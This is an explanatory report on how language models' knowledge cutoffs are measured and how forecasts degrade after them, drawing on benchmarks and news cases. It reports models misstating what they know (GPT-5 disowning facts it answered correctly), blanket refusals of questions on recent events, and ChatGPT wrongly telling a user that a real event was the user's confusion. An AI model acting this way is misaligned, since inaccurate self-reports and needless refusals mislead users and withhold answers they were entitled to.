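A model's self-reported cutoff is the date it gives when asked, which may differ from the cutoff its developer states. The effective cutoff has to be measured. Developers may also distinguish between the data a model has seen and what it reliably knows. Anthropic, for example, lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately, though both are January 2026 for Claude Fable 5.

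The term "effective cutoff" comes from Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, then measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure of each next piece of text as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest average perplexity, because the model's knowledge fits that month's articles best.

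Three older models best fitted the March 2020 versions of Wikipedia articles, the same month as their developers' copy of Wikipedia. The dates matched less closely for newer models. The training data of RedPajama, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA, included Wikipedia as it stood in March 2023, but the model best fitted the 2019 versions.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two reasons a model's effective cutoff can be earlier than the end of its data. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots, and even new snapshots contain a lot of old text. Developers also try to remove duplicates but miss slightly different versions of the same article, so several old versions can outweigh the latest one. The developers of FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites still gave the model an effective cutoff of about January 2020,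 three years before its web data ended.

Training data also covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, because people write about an event for years afterwards. A model whose training data ends in January has seen only the earliest reports about December.

A model can have a different effective cutoff for each topic or source. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone seeking tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is 2023 but whose version of the tax code is from 2022. Differences between sources also explain an apparent conflict with the verb-tense results, in which van Adrichem and colleagues report that perplexity estimates missed the training cutoff by 2.71 years on average, far more than their own method did. Perplexity on Wikipedia shows which version of Wikipedia a model fits best, and that version can be years older than the newest text in the training data. OLMo-7B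 had an implied year of 2022 but fitted the Wikipedia of early 2020 best.

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies such as Anthropic and xAI generally don't give outsiders. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. It used questions that nobody could reliably answer before the event, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The model DeepSeek-V3 scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

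| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's self-report | Measured drops in knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

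Among models in the benchmark whose developers had stated a cutoff, none reported a later one, and many reported one at least six months earlier. One possible reason is that developers train models to be cautious about recent events. Models may also repeat information about older models from their training data. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5.

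Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs like the one in February 2023 may mark the end of separate training phases. This is doubtful because, in their own results, the scores of at least eleven models from nine developers drop between 19 and 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a training phase in the same week. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web data that the companies share, seems a better explanation. The drop in December 2024 is much more convincing as a real cutoff, since it is close to the one Anthropic states.

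Refusals also complicate the measurement. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% and mostly gave wrong answers to the rest. A low score can therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that its developer trained it not to answer questions about recent events.

### FinDendro: what models know and what they claim to know

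Multiple-choice questions can get around refusals. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a benchmark built from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026. The facts cover twelve monthly series such as inflation and unemployment, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The researchers were mainly concerned with backtesting, in which a model "forecasts" past events as if it didn't know how they turned out.

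Each fact produced four separate prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, these were:

- **Value:** The model picked one of four figures: 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4%.
- **Recall:** The model picked again, but each figure appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.
- **Predict:** The prompt asked the model to predict the figure, and the options let it either claim to know the outcome already or call its answer a prediction.
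- **Dated prediction:** The options were the same as for "Predict", but the prompt told the model to assume that today was 31 May 2023.

A model can easily get some facts right without remembering them. For 47% of the numerical facts, repeating the previous month's figure gave the right option, so the researchers excluded these when measuring knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers weighted rises, cuts and unchanged rates equally. This left 1,340 "controlled" facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

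| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know (Recall) | Correct on facts it says it doesn't know | Claims to know already, without and with a past date | Accuracy, without and with a past date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
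| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly, but its claims work out to knowing only about 45% of them. Across all 2,226 facts, it claimed to know 38%.

The 61% in the table combines two different cases. For periods after its measured knowledge ends, GPT-5 said it didn't know any of the controlled facts and scored 33%, not far above chance. For earlier periods, it said it didn't know 46% of them, yet picked the right answer for 75% of those. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct answer, $55.51.

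Part of this gap may be reasonable caution. GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a fact. A person only 75% sure of a share price might also choose "I don't know" and offer a best guess. FinDendro allowed only a yes-or-no claim, and Qian and colleagues note that models might behave differently if they could answer in their own words or give a probability. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right and claimed to know 5%. For interest-rate decisions, every model's claims were much closer to its accuracy.

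The benchmark also compared the date each model's knowledge ended with the date it stopped claiming knowledge. For GPT-5, both fell in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff of September 2024. Individual claims can thus be unreliable even if, taken together, they stop at the right time. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for another seven quarters, until early 2023. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 had gaps of one quarter, although GPT-4o's grew to six when the researchers changed the threshold for deciding that knowledge had ended.

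Llama's result shows how much an effective cutoff can depend on the topic. LLMLagBench found that the model's knowledge of news lasted until 2023, while FinDendro found that the same model's knowledge of monthly economic figures ended in mid-2021. A user who asked it about an economic forecast could get figures two years older than the news in the same answer.

Telling GPT-5 to assume a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but left its accuracy almost unchanged. When told that it was 31 December 2020, the model still "predicted" $55.51 for Intel. For DeepSeek-V3.2, assuming a past date raised claims of prior knowledge from 37% to 46%, and accuracy didn't change either. In a simulated backtest on periods it knew about, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Only 39% of its answers were correct for periods after its knowledge ended,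 so its apparent forecasting skill was mostly memory.

Models trained only on text from before a fixed date would avoid the problem, but the ones available are too small to help. The researchers tested three families of these models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that their accuracy was close to chance both before and after the training cutoff. FinDendro covers only one country's financial data, and the strongest model tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old. Still, the results don't suggest that the problem fades as models improve, since GPT-5 had the most knowledge and also one of the largest gaps between its actual and claimed knowledge.

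### Chatbots that denied the news

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A few hours later, journalists at Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots why this had happened. ChatGPT's model had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. It replied, "That didn't happen," according to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that it blamed the user's "confusion" on things such as sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

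Claude also began by saying that it had no information about an invasion, and that none had happened as of its cutoff in January 2025. It then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events correctly.

Wired blamed ChatGPT's error on its old training data. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the fault was in how the system decided whether to search. More coverage was available by 5 January, but that can't explain a first answer given without searching.

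This kind of failure is especially likely for breaking news. If a system decides whether to search partly by judging whether the model already knows the answer, a model unaware of an event has no particular reason to search for it. ChatGPT's reply also treated the event's absence from its training data as evidence that it hadn't happened, but that absence is no evidence because the event took place sixteen months after the cutoff.

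In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, and it accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. It apologised after Karpathy gave it access to current information.

Search did not remove the problem completely. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, quotes Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning on questions about current events. The model had search results from that month, and at least one prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026. Its reasoning still described news about President Trump's second term as "alternate reality or satire" and raised the possibility that someone was testing it with invented material. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

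If a model treats its search results as possibly fictional, it may only waste time on a factual question. When estimating a probability, though, it might give those results too little weight, and the reader would see only the final number. Nobody appears to have measured how much this affects forecasts.

### Where an information date should come from

Suppose the campaign donor asks, "How recent is the information behind your 62%?" The model can give a date, but that date may come from fine-tuning examples, text about older models, or a line the developer put in the prompt. In LLMLagBench, the cutoffs that models reported were off by as much as three years. A model's own report is therefore weak evidence of its cutoff, and asking it to try harder gives it no new way to check.

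A developer could instead measure the effective cutoff with dated questions on the relevant topic and have the chatbot quote the result. For Candidate A, the questions would cover polls, candidates and campaign events, because a cutoff measured on share prices might be years off. Developers would need to repeat the measurement for each new model.

A single published cutoff can't serve both backtests and live forecasts, because the safe direction for an error differs between them. A researcher running a backtest should assume the latest possible cutoff, to avoid testing the model on outcomes that were in its training data. Someone relying on a live forecast should assume the earliest cutoff the measurements allow. For Llama-3.3-70B and economic data, this means December 2023 for the backtest and mid-2021 for the live forecast.

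If the model has searched the web, the software around it can record which documents it opened and when each was published. The donor could then see that the newest poll behind the 62% was from July, without relying on the model's own account. The log doesn't cover information from training, so an answer that draws on both needs the measured cutoff as well.

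## How forecasts worsen after the training data ends

Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 40% of the events before its training cutoff, and gets 65% of yes-or-no questions right when it has to forecast. Its accuracy is 40% + 0.6 × 65%, or 79%, on events before the cutoff and 65% on later ones. A chart of its accuracy over time would show a 14-point fall at the cutoff, even though its forecasting ability is the same for both periods.

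This apparent drop is easy to confuse with two real ones. A model's accuracy can fall for events further past its cutoff, because it has missed more of the news. Its calibration can also worsen. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model whose answers moved towards the base rate as its evidence aged would become less accurate but could stay well calibrated.

### A five-year decline in Daily Oracle

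The main early evidence comes from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025). For every day from January 2020 to December 2024, they used OpenAI models to turn six articles from outlets such as CNN and NPR into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. One question was which baseball player would go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024. Another model then filtered out questions that were obvious, unclear or answerable before the article appeared, which left 31,510.

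In the main test, eight models answered without access to news. Over the five years, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing scores 50%. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Dai and colleagues report these as declines of 21.55% and 11.33%, relative to the starting accuracy.

These averages include both recall and forecasting. Five of the models have known cutoffs, from September 2021 to July 2024, so the questions from 2020 tested all five on events in their training data. The researchers also calculated the average yearly change in accuracy before and after the cutoff.

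| Model | Cutoff | True-or-false, before and after cutoff | Multiple-choice, before and after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.8%, −12.4% | −6.3%, −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.8%, −2.0% | −4.2%, −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.3%, −3.4% | +0.1%, −0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | March 2023 | −2.0%, −6.5% | −2.2%, −1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | July 2024 | −1.4%, −3.7% | −4.5%, −4.1% |

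Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons and more slowly in four. GPT-4 shows both patterns, depending on the type of question. Accuracy probably declined before the cutoff because the training data covers recent months thinly, which also makes a model's effective cutoff earlier than its stated one.

Daily Oracle counts refusals as wrong answers, which exaggerates the decline. The open model Mixtral-8x7B refused to answer 14% to 28% of questions, and its true-or-false accuracy fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2024, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In a chatbot, declining to answer might have been better than guessing.

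Missing news seems to be only part of the cause. When the models could read the article that contained the answer, their accuracy approached 90%, but most still did worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues think the models' internal representations of the world had become outdated. A gradual change in the questions could have the same effect, and the researchers switched to different models for writing and checking questions in autumn 2024.

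### How much of the drop is lost memory

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of memory more directly by testing nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs and 276 resolved after all of them. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

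The later questions were barely harder for people. Metaculus forecasters' predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. This difference of 0.011 is less than a tenth of the models'.

Two of the models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, have training cutoffs a few months apart, which creates a natural experiment. Only DeepSeek's training data could include the outcomes of questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024.

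| Questions resolved | GPT-5.1 (cutoff September 2024) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (cutoff January 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October to December 2024 | 0.204 | 0.136 |
| After both cutoffs | 0.21 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek's forecasts were much better than GPT-5.1's on questions from late 2024, but slightly worse on questions resolved after both models' training data ended. In quarterly scores, each model's Brier score rose sharply at its own training cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek.

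If forecasts worsen because a model lacks recent news, they should worsen gradually. A model asked about events one week past its cutoff has missed only a week of news, so its forecasts should be almost as good as those for the week before. A sudden drop in accuracy, at a different date for each model and with almost no change for human forecasters, fits much better with another explanation, that the training data included the outcomes of events before the cutoff but not after it. Fitting a single trend line to scores from both sides of the cutoff makes much of this drop look like gradual decay.

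The FinDendro tests also showed that telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't solve the problem. Instructing the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed just 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. When the models also reasoned step by step, the remaining gap was 0.097 for those with special reasoning training and 0.067 for the others. In an automated check, about 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, so inspecting it would have missed most of the effect.

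Models can also partly remember events classed as unknown to them. One question that the paper classes as unknown to all the models was whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose cutoff is January 2025, gave this a 45% probability. In its reasoning, it cited a report from 25 November 2024 that a deal was close, despite the instruction to ignore everything after 2022. The ceasefire happened, and the model had apparently learned about the talks without reliably learning the result.

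Memory matters most for famous events. With the instruction in place, the gap between earlier and later questions was 0.111 for geopolitics and 0.010 for business.

This may explain why the Polymarket test by Li and colleagues, with newer Claude models, found no jump. All four Claude models scored slightly better on later questions (0.183 to 0.192) than on earlier ones (0.196 to 0.220). Many of the questions were about sports, cryptocurrency and the weather, and a model is unlikely to remember a particular day's temperature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still showed traces of memory. It scored 0.026 better on the most heavily traded third of questions than on the least traded third before the cutoff, but 0.019 worse after it.

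The later questions had more lopsided outcomes, which makes a low Brier score easier to get, so the models' better scores on them don't show that they forecast unknown events better. In Claude Opus's score, the miscalibration component improved from 0.023 to 0.012, while the discrimination component worsened from 0.048 to 0.034. Its advantage over the base rate, which is discrimination minus miscalibration, barely changed, going from 0.025 to 0.022. Opus seems to have hedged more on events it had never heard of, which made its forecasts better calibrated but less informative.

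Memory can also distort comparisons between models. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) asked models 120 questions without search, then removed every question that had opened before the model's cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff | Accuracy on all 120 | Accuracy after filtering | Questions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2% | 52.7% | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5% | 66.7% | 108 |
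| Gemini 3 Flash | January 2025 | 67.5% | 65.7% | 108 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% | 54.4% | 68 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | May 2025 | 60.0% | 52.9% | 68 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.3% | 53.4% | 118 |

GPT-5.4 fell from first place to last when 65 questions were removed. Its 52.7% on the remaining 55 has a margin of error of about 13 points, so its last place means little. But its score on the removed questions works out to 83%, and a 30-point difference is too large to put down to chance.

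Memorised facts probably explain only part of the drop, although Chi and colleagues treat it as a sign of memorisation. Their filter removes any question that opened before the cutoff, even if it resolved months later. Most of the full benchmark's questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, well after GPT-5.4's training data ended. For some of the removed questions, the training data probably contained recent background rather than the answer. Long-running questions may also be easier. The filtered result is a fairer measure of forecasting, but the size of the drop doesn't show how much the model had memorised.

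### Calibration errors on both sides of the cutoff

Few studies report calibration separately for events before and after a model's cutoff. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. Its questions were built from 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. Some questions described either the real result or an altered version that the source didn't support, and asked whether it would appear by a given date. Others asked which of four technical approaches would succeed, or in which month the result would appear.

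The table gives the expected calibration error for a sample of 500 questions, answered without web search. This is the average gap between the model's average stated confidence and its share of correct answers, across groups of answers with similar confidence. Larger groups get more weight, and an error of zero means perfect calibration.

| Question | GPT-5.4, before → after cutoff | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek R1 |
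| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will this real result appear? | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.215 → 0.221 |
| Will this altered result appear? | 0.338 → 0.211 | 0.187 → 0.193 | 0.497 → 0.564 |
| Which approach will succeed? | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.252 → 0.332 |
| When will the result appear? | 0.321 → 0.339 | 0.311 → 0.251 | 0.497 → 0.278 |

The error rose in eight of the twelve comparisons, but by less than 0.01 in three of those eight. It fell in the other four, sometimes by a lot. This isn't evidence that forecasts generally get worse after the cutoff.

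The first two rows are also hard to interpret. The right answer is always "yes" for real results and "no" for altered ones, so the errors depend heavily on how readily a model says yes. Smaller samples also raise the measured error, because chance differences within each group count as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's answers fall evenly into ten groups, with a true chance of about 70% in each. Its expected calibration error would be about 0.06 on 377 questions and 0.10 on 123, which are GPT-5.4's sample sizes before and after its cutoff. The rise from 0.109 to 0.152 could be largely due to the smaller sample.

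Accuracy changed little at the cutoff. All the models scored close to 50% on whether a result would appear, and having training data from after publication hardly helped. Accuracy on choosing between approaches was three to six points lower after the cutoff, though GPT-5.4 still answered 79% correctly. Most of these results are obscure compared with an election, so the training data contained less about them.

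The models also tended to expect results too late, with median errors ranging from 4 to 26 months. Wu and colleagues see this as a systematic bias, but even a good forecaster would look too pessimistic on this set. Every result in it had appeared by March 2026, and results that took longer than expected couldn't be included.

### When a model misremembers the past

A forecast about a new event often draws on similar past events, which models can misremember. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, asked models about 100 events from before their cutoffs. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about politics and the weather was false. GPT-5 was more careful, and everything it claimed to recall about events in politics and economics was correct.

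In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested whether such mistakes go along with bad forecasts. They used 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved between January 2023 and January 2025, and 1,350 with later dates. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each forecast, they found the ten past questions with the most similar wording and checked how well the model recalled their outcomes.

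Recalling past outcomes wrongly was more strongly associated with worse forecasts than failing to recall them. A model's forecast loss was about 0.02 higher for each of the ten past outcomes it recalled wrongly instead of partly correctly, and about 0.007 higher for each one it couldn't recall. The comparison was between models answering the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. The link between recall and forecasting disappeared when the researchers substituted dissimilar past questions.

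These results don't prove that bad recall causes bad forecasts, since sparse training data on a topic could produce both. Many of the later questions were also still open, so the researchers could only measure how far those forecasts were from the market price, not how wrong they were. Still, the finding suggests that thin coverage of the months before a cutoff could do more harm than no coverage, if it leaves a model with false beliefs about how recent events ended. Bhaskara and colleagues didn't sort the errors by date, so this is a guess.

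### Forecasts as resolution approaches

Forecasts tend to be more accurate over shorter horizons even when the evidence is up to date, because less can change in a day than in a month. Chi and colleagues gave three models access to articles published before a simulated date and moved that date closer to resolution. Accuracy rose from 62–65% in the first third of a question's lifetime to 77–80% one day before resolution.

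Most of this improvement comes from the events becoming easier to predict. A coherent forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 when giving a probability of 50%, and 0.09 when giving 90%. To judge skill at different horizons, researchers therefore need to compare each forecast with another forecaster's from the same moment.

Prophet Arena, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, uses market prices for this. It collects open events from Kalshi and schedules several forecasts of each before it resolves. Each time, every model gets the same news search results and the latest market prices. The published analysis covers 23 models and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, with 72,136 yes-or-no contracts. About 76% of the events were in sports and 7% in politics.

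Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market far from resolution, but the market did better close to resolution. Yang and colleagues conclude that markets take in breaking news faster. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models were given the latest prices and should have roughly matched the market by copying them. They must have moved away from the price in the wrong direction. The overall results below exclude forecasts from the last three hours before resolution, when the market's access to live information would dominate.

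| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return on $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |

GPT-5's lead over the market is well within the 0.006 margin of error. All five models were better calibrated than the market price, but someone betting on any one model's forecasts would have lost money. The models had fresh news and prices, so the calibration figures don't show how well calibrated they would be from memory alone, or how accurate their probabilities would still be for someone reading them three weeks later.

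### Against markets and skilled forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the longest-running comparison of AI systems with skilled human forecasters. Every two weeks it releases 500 questions, half from forecasting platforms and half generated from data such as share prices and counts of riots. It compares the AI systems with a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events.

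In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that, as of about October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028.

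The comparison is indirect because GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters never forecast the same questions. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, before GPT-4.5 existed. GPT-4.5 also did well on market questions largely by repeating the price in its prompt. Its answers correlated with those prices at 0.994, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. The prices were typically ten days old when forecasts were due, and Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could have done better just by looking up the current price.

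The projected month has passed, but a projection made in 2025 can't show that models have caught up. In Murphy's more recent experiment, on ForecastBench questions from late 2025, a GPT-5.4 agent without a belief state achieved a result equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.083. That is close to the superforecasters' 0.081, but the questions were different, the scores weren't adjusted for difficulty, and the prompts for market questions included the current price.

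Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are newer than any model in these comparisons. With search and current prices, the best models of 2026 are probably about as good as superforecasters on this kind of question. The older Prophet Arena results suggest that models roughly match markets overall but do worse than markets just before resolution. These comparisons don't apply to a chatbot answering from memory months after its cutoff. The Claude models in Li and colleagues' Polymarket test worked under roughly those conditions and only narrowly beat the base rate.

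### The shape of calibration decay

The available evidence suggests that forecasts worsen slowly, on average, after the cutoff. In Daily Oracle, Llama-3-8B's multiple-choice accuracy was falling by about 0.06 points a month around its cutoff and by about 0.13 points a month at the end of that year, a rate of roughly 1.6 points a year. Li and colleagues excluded questions that resolved soon after the cutoff, extending the excluded period in steps to 360 days. The Brier score on the remaining questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195, so the forecasts did not worsen steeply.

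Neither result measures calibration decay. Daily Oracle scores only whether answers are right, and Li and colleagues say they don't break down scores by time since the cutoff. The scientific forecasting study reports calibration errors, but only for two broad periods.

Forecasts may also not worsen along a single curve. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 wars had a 40% chance of a ceasefire within 30 days. A second group could contain 1,000 existing truces, each with a 40% chance of lasting 30 days and a constant daily risk of collapse. As before, the model repeats its 40% forecast on day 20.

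| Still undecided on day 20 | Number | "Yes" by day 30 | Share | Old forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wars without a ceasefire | 711 | 111 | 16% | 40% |
| Truces still holding | 543 | 400 | 74% | 40% |
| Both together | 1,254 | 511 | 41% | 40% |

The forecasts are badly wrong both for events that become less likely as time passes and for events that become more likely, yet a calibration test that pooled the two groups would find almost no error. A flat pooled curve therefore can't show that old probabilities are safe to use. Researchers would have to report results for each group separately.

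To measure properly how forecasts worsen as evidence ages, researchers would ask a model about the same undecided events on the same day and vary only the age of its evidence, for example from one day to six months. They would repeat this at several horizons, because a month's delay in the evidence may matter little for an event a year away but a great deal for one next week. Measuring a frequency near 70% to within five points takes about 320 events, so checking five levels of probability would take about 1,600 for each type of event and each horizon. By comparison, WorldReasoner's filter left between 55 and 118 questions per model.

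## Whether searching the web makes a forecast current

Web search can give a chatbot information newer than its training data. If the campaign donor had turned it on before asking about Candidate A on 20 September, the chatbot could have used that week's polls instead of relying on training data that ended in January. The answer will be current only if the chatbot runs a search, the search engine has already indexed the new pages, their dates are correct, they rank above older pages, and the chatbot identifies which pages no longer apply. If each of these five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the answer would be current about 59% of the time.

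### Whether the model searches at all

Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic tested how often its models search the web when asked about them (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). It wrote more than 200 prompts about candidates, voting procedures, polling, election dates and key races, and worded each in three ways. Claude Opus 4.7 ran a web search for 92% of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%.

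Anthropic concludes that people who ask about the midterms are "consistently routed to up-to-date information," but its test measured only whether a search ran, not how old the pages were, whether the model used them or whether the final answer was right. The three prompts that Anthropic published all mention 2026, which makes the need for a search fairly obvious. A donor might ask "Will Candidate A win?" without mentioning a date.

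A study from October suggests that AI systems can give outdated answers even when they search the web. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports interim results from the group Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers entered popular Google searches about 63 close races, word for word, into seven AI services. The 151,872 answers contained about ten citations each, so most presumably drew on web pages. Even so, 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact. The group judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

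About a third of Claude's answers to these voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Even if Claude skipped the search for 8% of the questions, as Opus 4.7 did in Anthropic's test, and got all of those wrong, that would account for only about a quarter of its errors. The comparison is rough because Gardner's announcement doesn't give the version of Claude or its settings.

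The announcement also doesn't separate outdated answers from answers that were never right. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) explains that voting procedures differ between states, often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. Old pages are therefore a likely cause of some errors. The researchers also asked about projected winners, but the announcement has no separate figure for those answers.

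### The date on a page and the date of its facts

When a chatbot searches the web, the search engine looks through copies of pages collected earlier by a crawler, a program that visits pages and stores them. If the crawler visits a news site every two days, a search can't find a new article until a day after it's published, on average. No public measurements of this delay seem to exist for the search tools inside chatbots. Even a one-day delay matters close to an event. With ten days left in the random-walk race from earlier, a 70% forecast typically moves by 4 to 11 points a day, depending on how accurate the polls are.

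The dates on pages are also unreliable. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, assembled 17.4 million news articles that a crawler had collected between June 2024 and September 2025. The articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029, so Lu and Zhang used the date on which the crawler captured each article. Capture dates are safe for a backtest, because an article can't contain news from after its capture. They're less useful for a live forecast, because a crawler can capture a ten-year-old page today.

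Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, used a search service's date filter to find news from before a given day, but sometimes received later articles, a few of which revealed the answer. They removed the ones they found. A wrong date can make a forecaster look better than it is in a backtest, and in live use it can make an old article look new.

Even a correct publication date can mislead. Suppose a pollster interviews voters from 8 to 12 July and publishes the results on 20 July. A newspaper quotes the poll in a profile of Candidate A on 14 August. On 18 September an editor corrects a spelling mistake, and the page is now marked "Updated 18 September." When the chatbot opens the page on 20 September, it looks almost new, but the poll's interviews ended 70 days earlier.

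The interview dates don't show whether the poll still applies. If a third candidate dropped out on 1 September, a July poll that included this candidate describes a race that no longer exists, and a page published in July couldn't have included the withdrawal.

### Why an old page can outrank a new one

Many retrieval systems find documents by similarity. They turn each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about the same thing get similar lists. They then return the texts whose lists are closest to the question's. "Candidate A leads by four points" and "Candidate A trails by four points" are both close matches for a question about who is ahead, regardless of which is current.

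Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, measured the similarity of 98 pairs of statements on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Statements that reworded a fact had an average similarity of 0.800 to the original, and statements that contradicted it averaged 0.812. A contradiction may change only one number, such as a timeout raised from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds, whereas rewording a sentence changes most of its words. With only 22 contradictions and 32 rewordings, the 0.012 difference is too small to prove that updates are usually the closer match, but the two groups overlap heavily. Whatever cut-off Yadav chose, at least a third of the pairs it marked as rewordings were something else.

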